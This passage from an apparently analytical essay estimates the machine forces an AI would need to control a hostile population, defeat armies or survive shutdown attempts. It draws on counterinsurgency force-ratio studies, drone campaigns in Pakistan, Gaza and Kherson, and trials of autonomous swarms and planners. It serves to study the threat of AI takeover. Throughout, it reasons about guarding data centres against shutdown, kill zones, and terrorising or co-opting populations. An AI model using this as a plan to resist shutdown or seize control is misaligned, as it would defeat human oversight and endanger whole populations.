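| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| UN force in Cambodia | 2.2 |
| Police in the United States | 2.3 (3.1 with civilian staff) |
| Indian forces in Punjab | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British and local forces in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
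| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | about 20 |

Germany and Cambodia have the same figure, but the circumstances were very different. The constabulary in Germany policed people who had surrendered, and it was adequate for its limited tasks, such as keeping order and suppressing the black market. The UN force in Cambodia had no plausible ability to coerce or protect anyone outside the larger towns, and it relied on some 60,000 local police for ordinary law and order. A density of two or three per 1,000 is enough to police people who mostly obey, but these cases provide little evidence of what it would take to make them obey.

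The campaign in Punjab is also evidence against the idea that an AI could do without a large force simply by being ruthless. Human rights organisations had accused the forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and the campaign still took 115,000 soldiers and police. However, Punjab needed less than a third of the density of forces in Malaya.

American planners later treated 20 security personnel per 1,000 people as a rule for hard cases, but Quinlivan states no such rule. He calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and considers numbers necessary for success but not sufficient. His cases also include forces that did not win. Britain kept to about that ratio in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years, yet the armed groups still mattered, and Britain began to reduce its troops there only as part of a peace process. US military doctrine also dropped the figure.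 Small Wars Journal reports that the 2013 and 2014 revisions of the main counterinsurgency manuals contained no benchmark for troop density.

Statistical tests of whether troop density is related to the outcome of an insurgency have given mixed results. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016), by the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, summarised seven large studies. Three found a meaningful relationship and three found none, including the institute's own. Kneece's *Force Sizing For Stability Operations* describes work for the US defence department that found a relationship, and attributes part of the disagreement to how researchers calculate density. If 50,000 troops fight a revolt in a province of 2.5 million people, the density is 20 per 1,000 using the province's population, but only two per 1,000 using the whole country's 25 million. Researchers also disagree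 about what counts as success.

Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 study bears most directly on the rule because he tested such thresholds. Like Kneece, he found that counterinsurgents did better at higher densities, but he found no support for 20 per 1,000 as the threshold for winning. I therefore treat 20 as a rough figure for a serious effort against serious resistance. An AI might fail to gain control with a force that size or succeed with a smaller one.

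Comparing the size of the force with the number of insurgents, instead of the number of inhabitants, gives no firmer rule. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) describes a British study of 34 conflicts by Andrew Hossack. In that study, a government with ten times as many fighters as the insurgents had a 47% chance of success, and one with a hundred times as many had a 77% chance.

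### An estimate for machines

If one machine replaces one person, a force of 20 per 1,000 residents would take 600,000 machines in a country of 30 million people and 164 million machines for the world's 8.2 billion. At a police-like density of 2.5 per 1,000, it would take 75,000 machines for the country and about 20 million for the world.

But a machine is unlikely to replace exactly one soldier. If each soldier is on duty for 12 hours a day, a machine that never stopped could replace two. Real machines need charging and repairs, however. A small drone that flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour and a half is on duty only a quarter of the time. On the other hand, a machine with good sensors might watch as much ground as several soldiers. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

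| What each machine can do | Country, 20 per 1,000 | World, 20 per 1,000 | Country, 2.5 per 1,000 | World, 2.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one person | 600,000 | 164 million | 75,000 | 20.5 million |
| Works round the clock | 300,000 | 82 million | 37,500 | 10.3 million |
| Works two-thirds of the time | 450,000 | 123 million | 56,000 | 15.4 million |
| Works a quarter of the time | 1.2 million | 328 million | 150,000 | 41 million |
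| Works two-thirds of the time and covers three times the ground | 150,000 | 41 million | 19,000 | 5.1 million |

The figures in the police-like columns are probably too high for machines that work long hours, since a police officer on a 40-hour week is on duty for only about a quarter of the week. For the hard cases, the most doubtful assumption is that machines could cover more ground. One drone can watch a whole neighbourhood, but searching cellars, running checkpoints and taking people into custody don't scale in the same way, and occupations involve a great deal of this work. An AI might combine many cheap cameras with a smaller number of capable ground robots, but we can't work out the proportion from Quinlivan's figures.

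The table leaves out another advantage of machines. An AI could leave them in place, whereas soldiers sent abroad have to come home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that with six-month tours, deploying a third of a force gives each soldier only a year between tours, while deploying a fifth gives them two years. At those rates, keeping 600,000 soldiers in a foreign country would take an army of between 1.8 and 3 million.

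If the resistance destroyed 1% of a force of 600,000 machines each week, the AI would need 312,000 replacements a year to keep the force at the same size. Factories and supply chains would determine how long it would take to build such a force and whether people would have to help.

An AI could take one country or city at a time, moving on once each was secure. Quinlivan considered this approach for human armies and was sceptical because capitals have grown so large. Havana contained about 20% of Cuba's population and Bogotá about 15% of Colombia's, so securing even the capital would have taken a large force. An AI could also keep the existing police, whose numbers are roughly what peaceful places need. Most of the 111,000 full-time personnel in Malaya were police. But an AI that kept human police would depend on people who could stop obeying it.

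### Which aims the estimate fits

Force density is a suitable measure for only one of the four aims, controlling a population. For defeating armies, the square law applies, and the size of the force needed depends on how many weapons the armies have. An AI facing 10,000 drones of equal quality would need more than 10,000 of its own, whether the opposing country had one million people or 100 million.

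The size of the force an AI would need to survive shutdown attempts depends mainly on how many sites it has to guard. Suppose a self-sufficient AI had 1,000 data centres, power stations and factories, and guarded each with 500 machines. Those numbers are invented for illustration, but they would require half a million machines, about as many as it would take to occupy one hostile, medium-sized country and far fewer than it would take to occupy the world.

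Spreading a force like this makes it weaker than its total suggests. If 1,000 attackers, each as effective as one machine, surprised a single site, then under the square law they would destroy its 500 guards and have about 870 left, even though the whole force of 500,000 machines outnumbered them 500 to one. The AI would have to send help quickly or keep spare sites. A small human force could still do real damage, provided it could gather and move 1,000 attackers without being seen. An AI with only ten sites could put 50,000 machines at each.

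Neither calculation gives a size for a force meant to destroy a population. If a pathogen did most of the killing, the number of survivors would determine how many machines were needed.

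## What insurgencies and drone campaigns show about controlling a hostile population

The guerrilla equations suggest that an occupier who can find hidden fighters needs far fewer troops. Armies have been adding machines for more than a century, and for most of that time the machines seem to have made hidden fighters harder to find.

### Armies with more vehicles won less often

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels relied on guerrilla warfare and the fighting killed at least 1,000 people. They judged each war by its political result. A government won if it destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without concessions, drew if it granted some of the rebels' demands, and lost if it granted nearly all of them, even if it had won most of the battles.

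Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states' win rate fell similarly, from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson attribute modern armies' difficulty in defeating insurgencies to the way these armies supply themselves. Nineteenth-century armies bought or stole their food from local people. The soldiers were often brutal, but they learned who ran each village, who hated whom and who might inform. Modern armies bring their fuel, spare parts and food from home. They live on large bases, and many of their soldiers spend their time operating and repairing vehicles. Such an army meets fewer local people, so it struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". If it punishes both alike, bystanders have little to lose by joining the insurgents, who may at least protect them.

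To test the idea, they calculated how many soldiers each army had per armoured vehicle in the year before the war, and sorted the armies into four groups. The least mechanised group had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. In wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanised group cut a government's expected chance of winning by half, after allowing for terrain, type of regime, outside help for the rebels and several other factors. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from a 7% reduction to an 89% reduction. For wars since 1945, the estimated reduction was 61%, with an interval from 3% to 116%, even though a chance can't fall by more than 100%. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that mechanisation lowered a government's chance of winning than of how much it did so.

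The twentieth century also brought nationalism, decolonisation and mass media, any of which could have helped rebels. Lyall and Wilson checked for this by comparing wars within the same decade, and the more mechanised armies still did worse. They also found that states using more than 25 helicopters won only four of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. The helicopter result is less convincing because it counts helicopters sent during the war, and a government in trouble is more likely to send them.

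Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles for 17,000 soldiers. The 101st Air Assault Division had 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, for 20,000 soldiers. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot and many of them with Iraqi forces. The 4th was part of a task force of 35,000 that averaged 169 patrols a day, and the 4th's own patrols mostly stayed in their vehicles. A soldier from the 101st said it was impossible to make "eye/hand" contact at 20 to 30 miles an hour.

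Lyall and Wilson judged the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure, even though the 101st had only about three soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with five for the 4th. This is some evidence that information can make up for a low force density, but the 101st also had 70,000 Kurdish fighters in its area, whom the soldier count excludes, and the 4th had to occupy Saddam Hussein's home town. Lyall and Wilson call their evidence suggestive. It came partly from a survey of 25 soldiers and marines and from one author's service in Iraq.

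Later studies found a weaker pattern or a different cause. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli examined 66 wars that foreign powers fought against insurgents. The foreign powers achieved military success in 72% of the wars before 1946 and 48% of those since. This decline is much smaller than the one Lyall and Wilson found, perhaps because they counted political outcomes rather than military success. Military success may be the better guide to an AI's prospects, since an AI with no voters to answer to would have less reason to concede a war it was winning.

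In *Troops or Tanks?*, Van Wie and Walden (2022) studied operations in the Iraqi cities of Ramadi and Basra and concluded that how commanders used their units mattered more than how mechanised the units were. In a summary of this and a companion study, Van Wie explains that American and British units rotated through Iraq, which let researchers compare the effects of differently equipped forces. If he and Walden are right, a division with many tanks can do well under commanders who use it sensibly. This makes the historical record less discouraging for a machine force, although such a force would have no soldiers to send out on foot.

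### Could machines get the information another way?

An army without soldiers is beyond the end of Lyall and Wilson's scale, so we can't use their statistics to predict how it would do. If mechanized armies struggle against insurgents because they get too little information from local people, the success of an army of machines would depend on whether it could gather what soldiers learn by talking to those people.

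Part of the handicap now looks easier to remove than it did in 2009, when Lyall and Wilson thought no technology could substitute for this contact. They found that governments did worse where the population spoke more languages, and an AI could speak all of them. It could also store every conversation and share it with every other machine, whereas American units in Iraq went home after about a year and took much of their knowledge with them.

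AI-controlled forces would find it harder to gain people's trust. Soldiers told Lyall and Wilson that Iraqis talked more freely to units that shared their risks by patrolling on foot. Robots that can be replaced from a warehouse would not share those risks. But Iraqis also talked less to the 101st when they expected it to leave, because they did not yet trust the division that would replace it. An AI that plainly meant to stay could promise informants lasting protection and threaten people who refused to inform with lasting punishment.

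An AI's contact with the population would also depend on whether it needed people. If it employed them and bought things from them, it would deal with them daily, as the foraging armies did. A self-sufficient force would have less contact and might be as badly informed as the 4th Infantry Division, although it would also have less reason to care what people were doing.

Lyall and Wilson were puzzled that armies kept mechanising while losing wars against insurgents. Poor countries such as Angola and Yemen had some of the most mechanised armies, even though their main enemies were rebels. Lyall and Wilson suggest that governments buy tanks partly because they think a modern army should have them. An AI might not share this belief and could build one kind of machine for fighting armies and another for watching streets.

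### The drone campaign in Pakistan

Between 2004 and 2018, American drones attacked militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, a mountainous region on the Afghan border where the state had little presence. The main targets were al-Qaida, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban. The United States had no openly deployed troops there, so the campaign is among the closest precedents for machines policing a hostile area from above. Researchers still disagree about whether it reduced violence.

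Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without strikes in each of the region's seven districts from January 2007 to September 2011. Strikes tended to happen where violence was already high, so a simple comparison of places would make drones appear to increase violence. Johnston and Sarbahi controlled for fixed differences between districts and for changes that affected all of them in the same week. They argue that the remaining variation in strike timing was close to random, because cloud, a shortage of drones or an absent official could delay a strike by a week.

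The average district suffered 0.88 militant attacks on civilians and other non-combatants a week, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike, or about 23% fewer. Attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks. Violence did not rise in surrounding areas up to 150 kilometres away, which is evidence against militants simply having moved there. Johnston and Sarbahi found no firm evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike.

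A short-lived reduction in violence would be of little use to an occupier. But comparing weeks with and without drone strikes could miss a lasting one. If militants hid because they expected a strike at any time, violence would also fall in weeks without strikes, and the comparison would understate the drones' effect.

Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore addressed this by studying the whole drone programme in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019). They estimate that the programme reduced insurgent attacks in the affected area by nine to 13 a month, from about 21 in the year before it began, and monthly casualties by 51 to 86, from about 100. The damage done by the strikes accounts for only part of the decline. Much of it came from fear of the next strike, because insurgents trying to avoid detection could hardly travel, communicate or trust each other.

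Mir also interviewed surviving mid-level members of al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban. *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* reports that they complained of desertions and a shortage of fighters, and said nothing to suggest that anger about civilian deaths was bringing in large numbers of recruits. Commanders worried that the recruits who did come forward were spies. The model in which every bystander's death brings in new fighters may therefore understate the prospects of a government whose surveillance is good enough to make insurgents distrust newcomers. Interviews with survivors are weak evidence about recruitment, but they are better than the guesses much of this debate relied on.

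Drones alone did not achieve this. Mir's *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018) compares two phases of the campaign in Pakistan. From 2004 to 2007, al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban recruited widely and expanded their bases. From 2008 to 2014, they lost bases, fighters and internal unity. Mir attributes the change to improvements in the United States' knowledge of the local population and its ability to act on a lead before the target moved. The detailed knowledge came from intercepted calls, prolonged aerial surveillance and Pakistani intelligence. Mir found that the United States struggled in both areas in Yemen, where it had less surveillance, a weaker local partner and stricter rules for strikes. He adds that in Pakistan, the army then had to consolidate the gains on the ground.

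Mahmood and Jetter (2019) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, a study of 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. They used wind to separate the effect of the strikes from the violence that prompted them. If wind affects terrorism only by changing when drones can strike, then changes in terrorism that follow the wind must be due to the strikes. They estimate that the strikes caused 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and 2,964 deaths.

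These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different areas. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for effects within 150 kilometres of a strike, and Mir and Moore studied the area where the drones flew. Mahmood and Jetter counted attacks across Pakistan. Gartzke and Walsh argue in *The drawbacks of drones* that strikes encouraged militants to move their operations to cities. Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, is far outside the 150-kilometre radius. A campaign could therefore reduce violence in the mountains while increasing it in the country as a whole.

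Evidence from other countries tends to suggest that armed drones reduce terrorism. The MIT Center for International Studies describes a study in which obtaining them led to about six fewer terrorist attacks a year (a 35% drop) and 31 fewer deaths (a 75% drop). The researchers were more confident that terrorism fell than they were about the size of the drop, because the figures changed with their statistical assumptions.

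For an AI, the most important result from Pakistan is that disrupting the militants took little force. Even in 2010, the busiest year, the United States carried out only about 120 strikes in a region of more than three million people. An occupation with 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants would have needed about 64,000 people. This comparison makes the drones look more effective than they were, because they never controlled the population. They did not collect taxes, guard roads or protect anyone who wanted to defy the Taliban. But an AI trying to survive shutdown would not need to do those things either. It might only need its enemies to be too frightened to use a telephone or meet in groups.

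The campaign also depended heavily on Pakistani agents and local informants, who told the Americans where to look. An AI could replace the analysts more easily than the informants, at least in a region where people were poor, had few electronic devices and knew to avoid using them. In a modern city it might hardly need informants, because it could learn so much from phones, cameras and bank records.

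### Picking targets from data in Gaza

During the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel had a great deal of data about a small population and used an AI system called Lavender to pick out suspected members of armed groups. According to Vision of Humanity, a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, Lavender flagged about 37,000 potential targets, and human analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike.

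At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Reviewers still gave the authorisation, but in 20 seconds they could do little more than confirm that a name was on the list. Before such systems, compiling a list this long would have taken a large intelligence staff, some of whom might have objected.

The figures come from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation of Lavender for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the people flagged were not militants or were only loosely connected to a militant group, and that reviewers often checked only that the target was a man. If the rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and says its systems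 help analysts, who must verify each target themselves.

A 10% error rate, which might sound low for a war in which fighters dress as civilians, covers only mistakes in choosing the target and leaves out everyone else in the building. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. A looser definition makes the target list longer and the error rate lower without any improvement in how the machine identifies people.

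Lavender nevertheless weakens the argument that machines cannot find people who hide among civilians. If the reports are even roughly right, software can use surveillance data to identify tens of thousands of people, most of whom have some link to the enemy. The 4th Infantry Division could hardly have done that in 2003.

Finding so many suspects did not give Israel control of Gaza. Israel still sent in a large ground army, and when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war, Hamas was still armed and policing part of the territory. An AI with more machines and no concern for foreign opinion might have gone further. But it is hard to think of a place where targeting from data should have had a better chance of ending resistance. Gaza is tiny, with about two million people. Israel could close the territory's borders and had an overwhelming advantage in surveillance and firepower.

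### Emptying a place without governing it

An army that cannot tell fighters from civilians can attack everyone. Lyall and Wilson suggest that this is why governments frustrated by a guerrilla war so often turn to mass killing. With small drones, a government can carry out such killing from a distance, one person at a time.

The clearest case is Kherson, a Ukrainian city on the west bank of the Dnipro, within drone range of Russian forces across the river. In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that short-range drones had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more since July 2024, along more than 100 kilometres of the riverbank. It found that Russian military units flew the drones from the east bank. The pilots could see through the drones' cameras that they were attacking people on foot, in cars or in ambulances. The commission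 concluded that these killings were crimes against humanity. In October 2025 it reported that the attacks had spread to neighbouring regions and had driven thousands of people from their homes, and it added the crime of forcible transfer. Russia denies targeting civilians.

These attacks killed few people for a war of this size, but they emptied neighbourhoods because nobody could go out to buy food or wait for a bus without listening for a drone. As in Pakistan, the drones frightened many more people than they hit. The Russian units did not have to identify anyone, hold any ground or cross the river.

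Russia's drone attacks did not give it control of Kherson. Ukraine still governed the city, and Russia could not police the streets, force people to work or stop soldiers from moving in. Drones flown from across a river can make a place very hard to live in, but somebody has to be there to run it.

A self-sufficient AI, which would not need the residents as workers, might declare a zone 20 kilometres wide around its data centres and factories and attack anything that entered. It could then do without the checkpoints, informants and police that make occupations so expensive. In Kherson, jamming, nets over the roads and Ukrainian soldiers gave people some protection from drones, and many of them stayed. Resistance fighters approaching such a zone would need at least as much protection.

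The drones over Kherson had human pilots, so the attacks required a crew for every drone in the air and a steady supply of people willing to kill civilians. Software that could recognise a human figure and steer towards it would remove most of that labour. Attacking anyone in an area is the easiest task in this section to automate.

### When the rebels have drones too

In Pakistan and Gaza, the stronger side had nearly all the drones. Irregular fighters have since gained air power of their own by using cheap civilian models. Myanmar is the best example of what happens when both sides have drones.

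After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups began arming hobby and farm drones, well before the army made much use of small drones. In late 2023, drones helped an alliance of ethnic armies overrun many army positions near the Chinese border. The army had jets and artillery, but its scattered outposts had little defence against small drones.

The army then caught up. It bought drones and jammers in large numbers, many of them from China, and set up drone units. In 2025 it recovered several of the towns it had lost. Conscription and Chinese pressure on the northern groups to stop fighting also helped. Still, the resistance's advantage lasted perhaps two or three years and depended on imported equipment that the army could buy in larger quantities.

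Mexican drug cartels adopted drones about as quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures of five cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the growth in attacks began before those reports. The cartels wanted to protect their business and fight their rivals, not to overthrow the government. Their attacks show that an armed group can acquire a new weapon within a year or two without a state's help, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can use that weapon to beat a state.

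An AI would probably adapt faster than Myanmar's generals did. If a resistance group found a way past its defences, the AI could update the software on all its machines within hours, whereas an army would have to retrain people. The resistance would also have trouble replacing its drones if the AI controlled the factories or the ports. Myanmar's rebels were able to buy theirs on the world market because nobody had both the power and the desire to stop them.

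### What an AI would take away from insurgents

Insurgents rarely beat a stronger army in battle. Those that have won usually had help from abroad, outlasted an opponent who could go home, or both. Whether insurgents could wear down an AI in the same way depends on which of these advantages the AI would remove.

Outside help has made the largest difference to whether governments defeat insurgencies. In Lyall and Wilson's data for wars since 1918, a government's expected chance of winning was 87% lower against rebels who had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country than against rebels with neither. For wars since 1945, it was 68% lower. These estimates are also imprecise, but larger than those for mechanisation over the same periods. An article in Military Strategy Magazine likewise argues that Western counterinsurgency is likely to succeed only against small insurgencies without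 support from across a border.

Rebels would still have this advantage if an AI controlled only their country. Neighbouring governments would have an unusually strong reason to arm and shelter them, since they might be next. But those governments would also have to consider retaliation by the AI, and fear of retaliation has restrained many governments that sympathised with a rebellion. If the AI defeated or deterred every other state, the rebels would have nowhere to retreat to and nobody to supply them. Hardly any insurgency in the past century has succeeded without at least one of these. A rival AI might replace a foreign sponsor, on whatever terms suited it.

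The occupier's limited will to fight is the rebel advantage that an AI would remove most completely. An AI would have no voters, grieving families or soldiers waiting for their tours to end. It could lose machines every week and keep fighting for as long as it could replace them. The rebels would then have to destroy machines faster than the AI built them, whereas earlier rebels only had to make the war seem not worth continuing.

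It is unclear how much this would help the AI. If impatient voters were the main reason that governments lost, dictatorships should have done much better than democracies, but Lyall and Wilson found no clear difference between them since 1918. More democratic governments did somewhat worse after 1945, but stable democracies did not stand out. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan even though its leaders did not have to win elections. Dictators do run short of money and loyal soldiers, so an AI that needed neither could still keep fighting longer than any of them.

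In wars since 1918, foreign occupiers' expected chance of winning was 59% lower than that of governments fighting at home. One reason may be that a foreign army can leave, and everyone knows it. Another, given by Lyall and Wilson, is that people resent foreign rule. The historical data cannot separate the two effects. An AI could solve the first problem but make the second much worse, because a machine ruler might unite people who otherwise disagree.

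Rebels could still hide among people who would rather not help the occupier. The campaigns in Pakistan and Gaza suggest that hiding this way protects fighters less than it used to, particularly where everyone carries a phone, but it still protected enough of them in both places for their organisations to survive. A few thousand hidden fighters could make it dangerous to run a railway with human staff, but might have no effect on a guarded site in an uninhabited area.

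Governments have often dealt with this problem by getting local people to fight for them. Military Strategy Magazine treats Chechnya as a success for Russia and describes such campaigns as combining attacks on rebels and alliances with local elites. Chechens who changed sides knew the rebels' families, villages and hiding places better than any Russian could. An AI could probably recruit such allies too. As long as they stayed loyal, they would give it information that its machines lacked.

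## What tests of machines against human fighters and commanders show

The drones over Pakistan and Kherson had human pilots, and officers decided where to send them. Engineers have tested whether software could do either job by giving it and skilled people the same tasks in mock air combat, drone races and planning exercises. They have also measured how many vehicles one person can supervise.

### Flying against champions

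DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force pilot. But the simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft must estimate from its sensors. The fights were also one against one, at close range and with guns only. The software often scored by firing head-on as the two aircraft closed, which pilots are not allowed to do in training because the aircraft might collide.

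Drone races are a harder test in one respect, because the software has to fly a real machine using only data from its onboard sensors. In *Nature* in 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a racing drone that steered itself with a camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer. It raced three human champions through seven gates on an indoor course and won 15 of 25 races. It also flew the fastest lap, by half a second. Swift lost four of its ten losing races after colliding with the other drone and four after hitting a gate. The course never changed, and Swift had trained for it in simulation.

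In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology with a single camera beat three former world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. At the next championship there, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat the best autonomous drone. The best people and the best software seem about equally good at racing. In a large force, equal skill would favour the machines, because human champions are few and take years to train, while an army could copy the software to every drone it owned.

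The most realistic tests used full-sized fighter jets. In September 2023, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the fights. The flights are good evidence that software can dogfight safely, but not that it can beat a human pilot in a real aircraft, because DARPA and the Air Force did not publish who won.

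Close dogfights are also rare now, because fighters carry missiles that can hit targets far beyond the pilot's sight. The companies Saab and Helsing tested software for this long-range combat in May and June 2025. The software flew a Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to fire. On one flight, the opponent was another real Gripen. The companies called the flights a success, but they were assessing their own product.

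### One person and a hundred vehicles

Trials of human supervision show how much of the work of running a large group of machines can already be done by software. That makes them useful even though an AI acting for itself would not use a human supervisor.

The most thoroughly documented trials were part of OFFSET. The programme was designed for future small infantry units that would use large teams of air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, 2021). Two contractors built swarms for it, and the last of its six field experiments took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021.

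*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a project whose team deployed 110 vehicles in one shift. Two commanders shared command in that shift, some of the vehicles available were simulated, and the radio network kept failing. Across 12 shifts, the commander was not overloaded in 97% of measurements, so the figure is a measure of workload rather than a success rate. People often misreport the result. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College writes that one human could control 110 drones 97% of the time. His numbers appear to come from this project.

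In the main shifts with one commander, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles. On DARPA's visitor day, one person got 74 of them moving in the first 35 minutes and later reached 103, including simulated ones. Northrop Grumman built the other swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues at the company, reports that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. In a 2015 forerunner of OFFSET, two people controlled 50 drones.

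Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. They found overload in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, and the longest spell lasted just over four minutes. However, both commanders had helped develop the system. Their virtual-reality headsets also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The 3.2% figure is rather uncertain because watching the swarm was probably a large part of the job.

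In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing from a set of prepared plays. The commander usually ordered a task, such as a search of a building's exterior, rather than steering vehicles, and the software picked suitable ones and planned their routes. The work was hardest when something broke or when the commander had to choose vehicles one at a time. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to tell real drones from simulated ones, since launching a real one by mistake could have injured the crew. The number of vehicles one person can supervise therefore depends largely on how often the vehicles need help, and better software should keep raising that number.

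The swarm replaced much less of the other work:

| Job | Who did it at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|
| Aiming | The vehicles, by reading coded tags that stood for enemies and civilians |
| Piloting | The vehicles, with some help when they blocked each other |
| Planning | People wrote the mission plans beforehand, and the commander adapted them |
| Servicing | People changed batteries, restarted vehicles and fixed software |
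| Supplying | People brought the vehicles to the launch area and set them out |
| Authorising | The commander launched each phase after checking that the crew were clear |

As with the Predator, removing the pilots left most of the ground crew in place. Lacey also mentions a Chinese announcement that one soldier could control 200 drones, but he gives no source. The claim is believable given the American results, but the number of drones per operator doesn't include the people who charged and carried them.

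### Planning faster than a staff

Software has a clearer lead over people in planning, at least in exercises. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human battle managers worked on the same problems, such as which aircraft to send against a target. In the second experiment, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The Air Force said the software made errors about as often as those teams did.

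The Air Force reported that in the third experiment, 97% of the best software's plans were workable and tactically sound. The human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. This compares the best of several programs with the human teams overall, and the Air Force both set the problems and judged the answers. A few months earlier, Major General Robert Claude had described a test in which the software was much faster than the human planners, but not all of its plans were workable. The software may have improved in that time, or the later problems may have suited it better.

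More options help only if someone can choose well among them. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three ways of organising a military staff around AI and favoured small, adaptable teams. They think AI can cut the time needed for a decision from days to minutes. In their design, people still check the AI's recommendations and take over if the network fails. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military.

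Some evidence also comes from a real war. Lacey credits Maven, an American targeting system, and the language model Claude with making it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That pace would be beyond most human staffs, but the number of strikes doesn't show whether the targets were well chosen.

### Lindsay and Scharre on machine command

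In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI's success in business is a poor guide to how well it would work in war. He describes AI as a way of making predictions, which includes filling in any missing information, such as the name of an object in a photograph. Predictions are useful only to someone who has good data and has decided which outcomes to pursue. Businesses usually have both, because laws, technical standards and regular customers keep their data orderly, and the people in a company can more or less agree on its goals.

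War gives machine learning few examples to learn from, because battles are rare, and the enemy hides and changes its methods. Generals, ministers and allies also disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning, and finds that war seldom meets them. One condition is that whatever the machine is learning should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates expect, that condition will be harder to meet.

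Lindsay draws on an older argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. The system's software would have had to work the first time, in a battle that nobody could rehearse. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

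This part of the argument is dated, because Lindsay was writing when ChatGPT was new and AI systems have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks and at programming. An AI that could find and fix its own faults during a battle would not need the helicopter, but a well-deceived system might not detect the fault.

Lindsay's argument also weakens if the commander is an AI with its own aims. He considers judgment, meaning deciding what matters, to be a human task. But an AI acting against human wishes would already have preferences, and copies of it might not disagree over war aims as ministries do. It would still lack good data. Lindsay accepts that military automation works on stable, well-defined problems. Shooting at anything that approaches a fixed site is close to such a problem, but governing a hostile city is not. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI could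 control a population than that it could defend its data centres.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects machines to take over much of command. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no general could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. Software could coordinate 10,000 drones directly, attack from several sides at once and adjust as the enemy reacted. Warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s. Scharre imagines such automatic combat spreading along a whole front over several decades, until it moves too fast for people to do more than change the general instructions.

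Scharre shares some of Lindsay's doubts. He says AI often performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and thinks human judgment will probably keep some value in war. He gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet system built to warn of a surprise American attack. It depended on reports from KGB agents, who sent in worthless information because their superiors rewarded them for reporting.

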